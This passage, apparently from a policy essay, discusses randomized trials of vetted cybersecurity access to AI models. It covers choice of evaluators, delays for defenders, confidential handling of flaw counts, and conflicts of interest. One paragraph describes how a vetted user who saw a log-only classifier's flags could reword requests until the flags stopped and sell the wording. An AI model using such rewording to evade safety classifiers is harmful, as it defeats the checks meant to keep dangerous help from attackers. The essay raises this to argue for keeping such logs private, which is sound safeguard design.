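Critics want broader access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers consider the program far short of what OpenAI promised, and Mowshowitz agrees. Even full access wouldn't settle who should run an access trial. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about Hugging Face becoming an evaluator. Hugging Face learned from its July break-in what can happen when a request is blocked, but because of that experience it isn't a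 neutral judge of safeguards.

A single evaluator could also run the same trial at several companies, which would help account for users who switch between them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment that included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so cooperation on that scale is possible.

### Objections to a trial

The most serious objection to a trial is that it withholds useful tools from defenders. This objection is weaker where places are limited, because some applicants have to wait anyway. If reviewers have 100 applications and clear ten at the end of each week, the average wait is 5.5 weeks in any order. A random order changes who waits longest, and a hospital under attack shouldn't have to wait behind a firm with no urgent work. The company can admit urgent cases immediately and leave them out of the trial, but the results then won't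 apply to them.

This answer fails where nothing is scarce. Anthropic aims to review Defense applications in two days, so delaying some of them for two months would leave defenders worse off purely for research. Random invitations are better there because everyone can still apply. A log-only classifier is another option, since it doesn't delay anyone.

Security teams may also worry about revealing unpatched flaws. A trial needs only the number of flaws and their severity, which an evaluator can check confidentially. It shouldn't wait for public disclosure, which may take a long time. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, for example, doesn't commit to strict timelines for publishing flaws that OpenAI finds in other organizations' software.

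Detailed results could help attackers find gaps in the safeguards. Attackers would learn little from a fallback rate for all security workers that they couldn't learn by trying a few requests, and OpenAI has already published completion rates for its tiers. Rates for narrow types of requests are riskier, because attackers could see which requests usually get through. The log of a log-only classifier is riskier still. If vetted users could see it, a dishonest one could reword a request until the flags stopped and then sell the wording to people without access. The company should keep the log from users and publish rates only for broad categories.

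A company that runs the trial itself would also be evaluating its own rules. Its incentives are mixed, since a large effect would make vetted access look valuable but also suggest that the safeguards hinder standard users a lot. It could still choose an outcome measure that favors it or stop the trial when the results suit it. Publishing the plan in advance would make both easier to notice. Outsiders could also check the draw if the company published a numbered list of anonymous applicants and then ordered them by applying a fixed formula to the winning numbers of a later state lottery.

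Paying the evaluators creates a milder conflict of interest. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors regardless of their results, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If an access trial used the same arrangement, at least one body outside the company's management would see the numbers withheld from the public.
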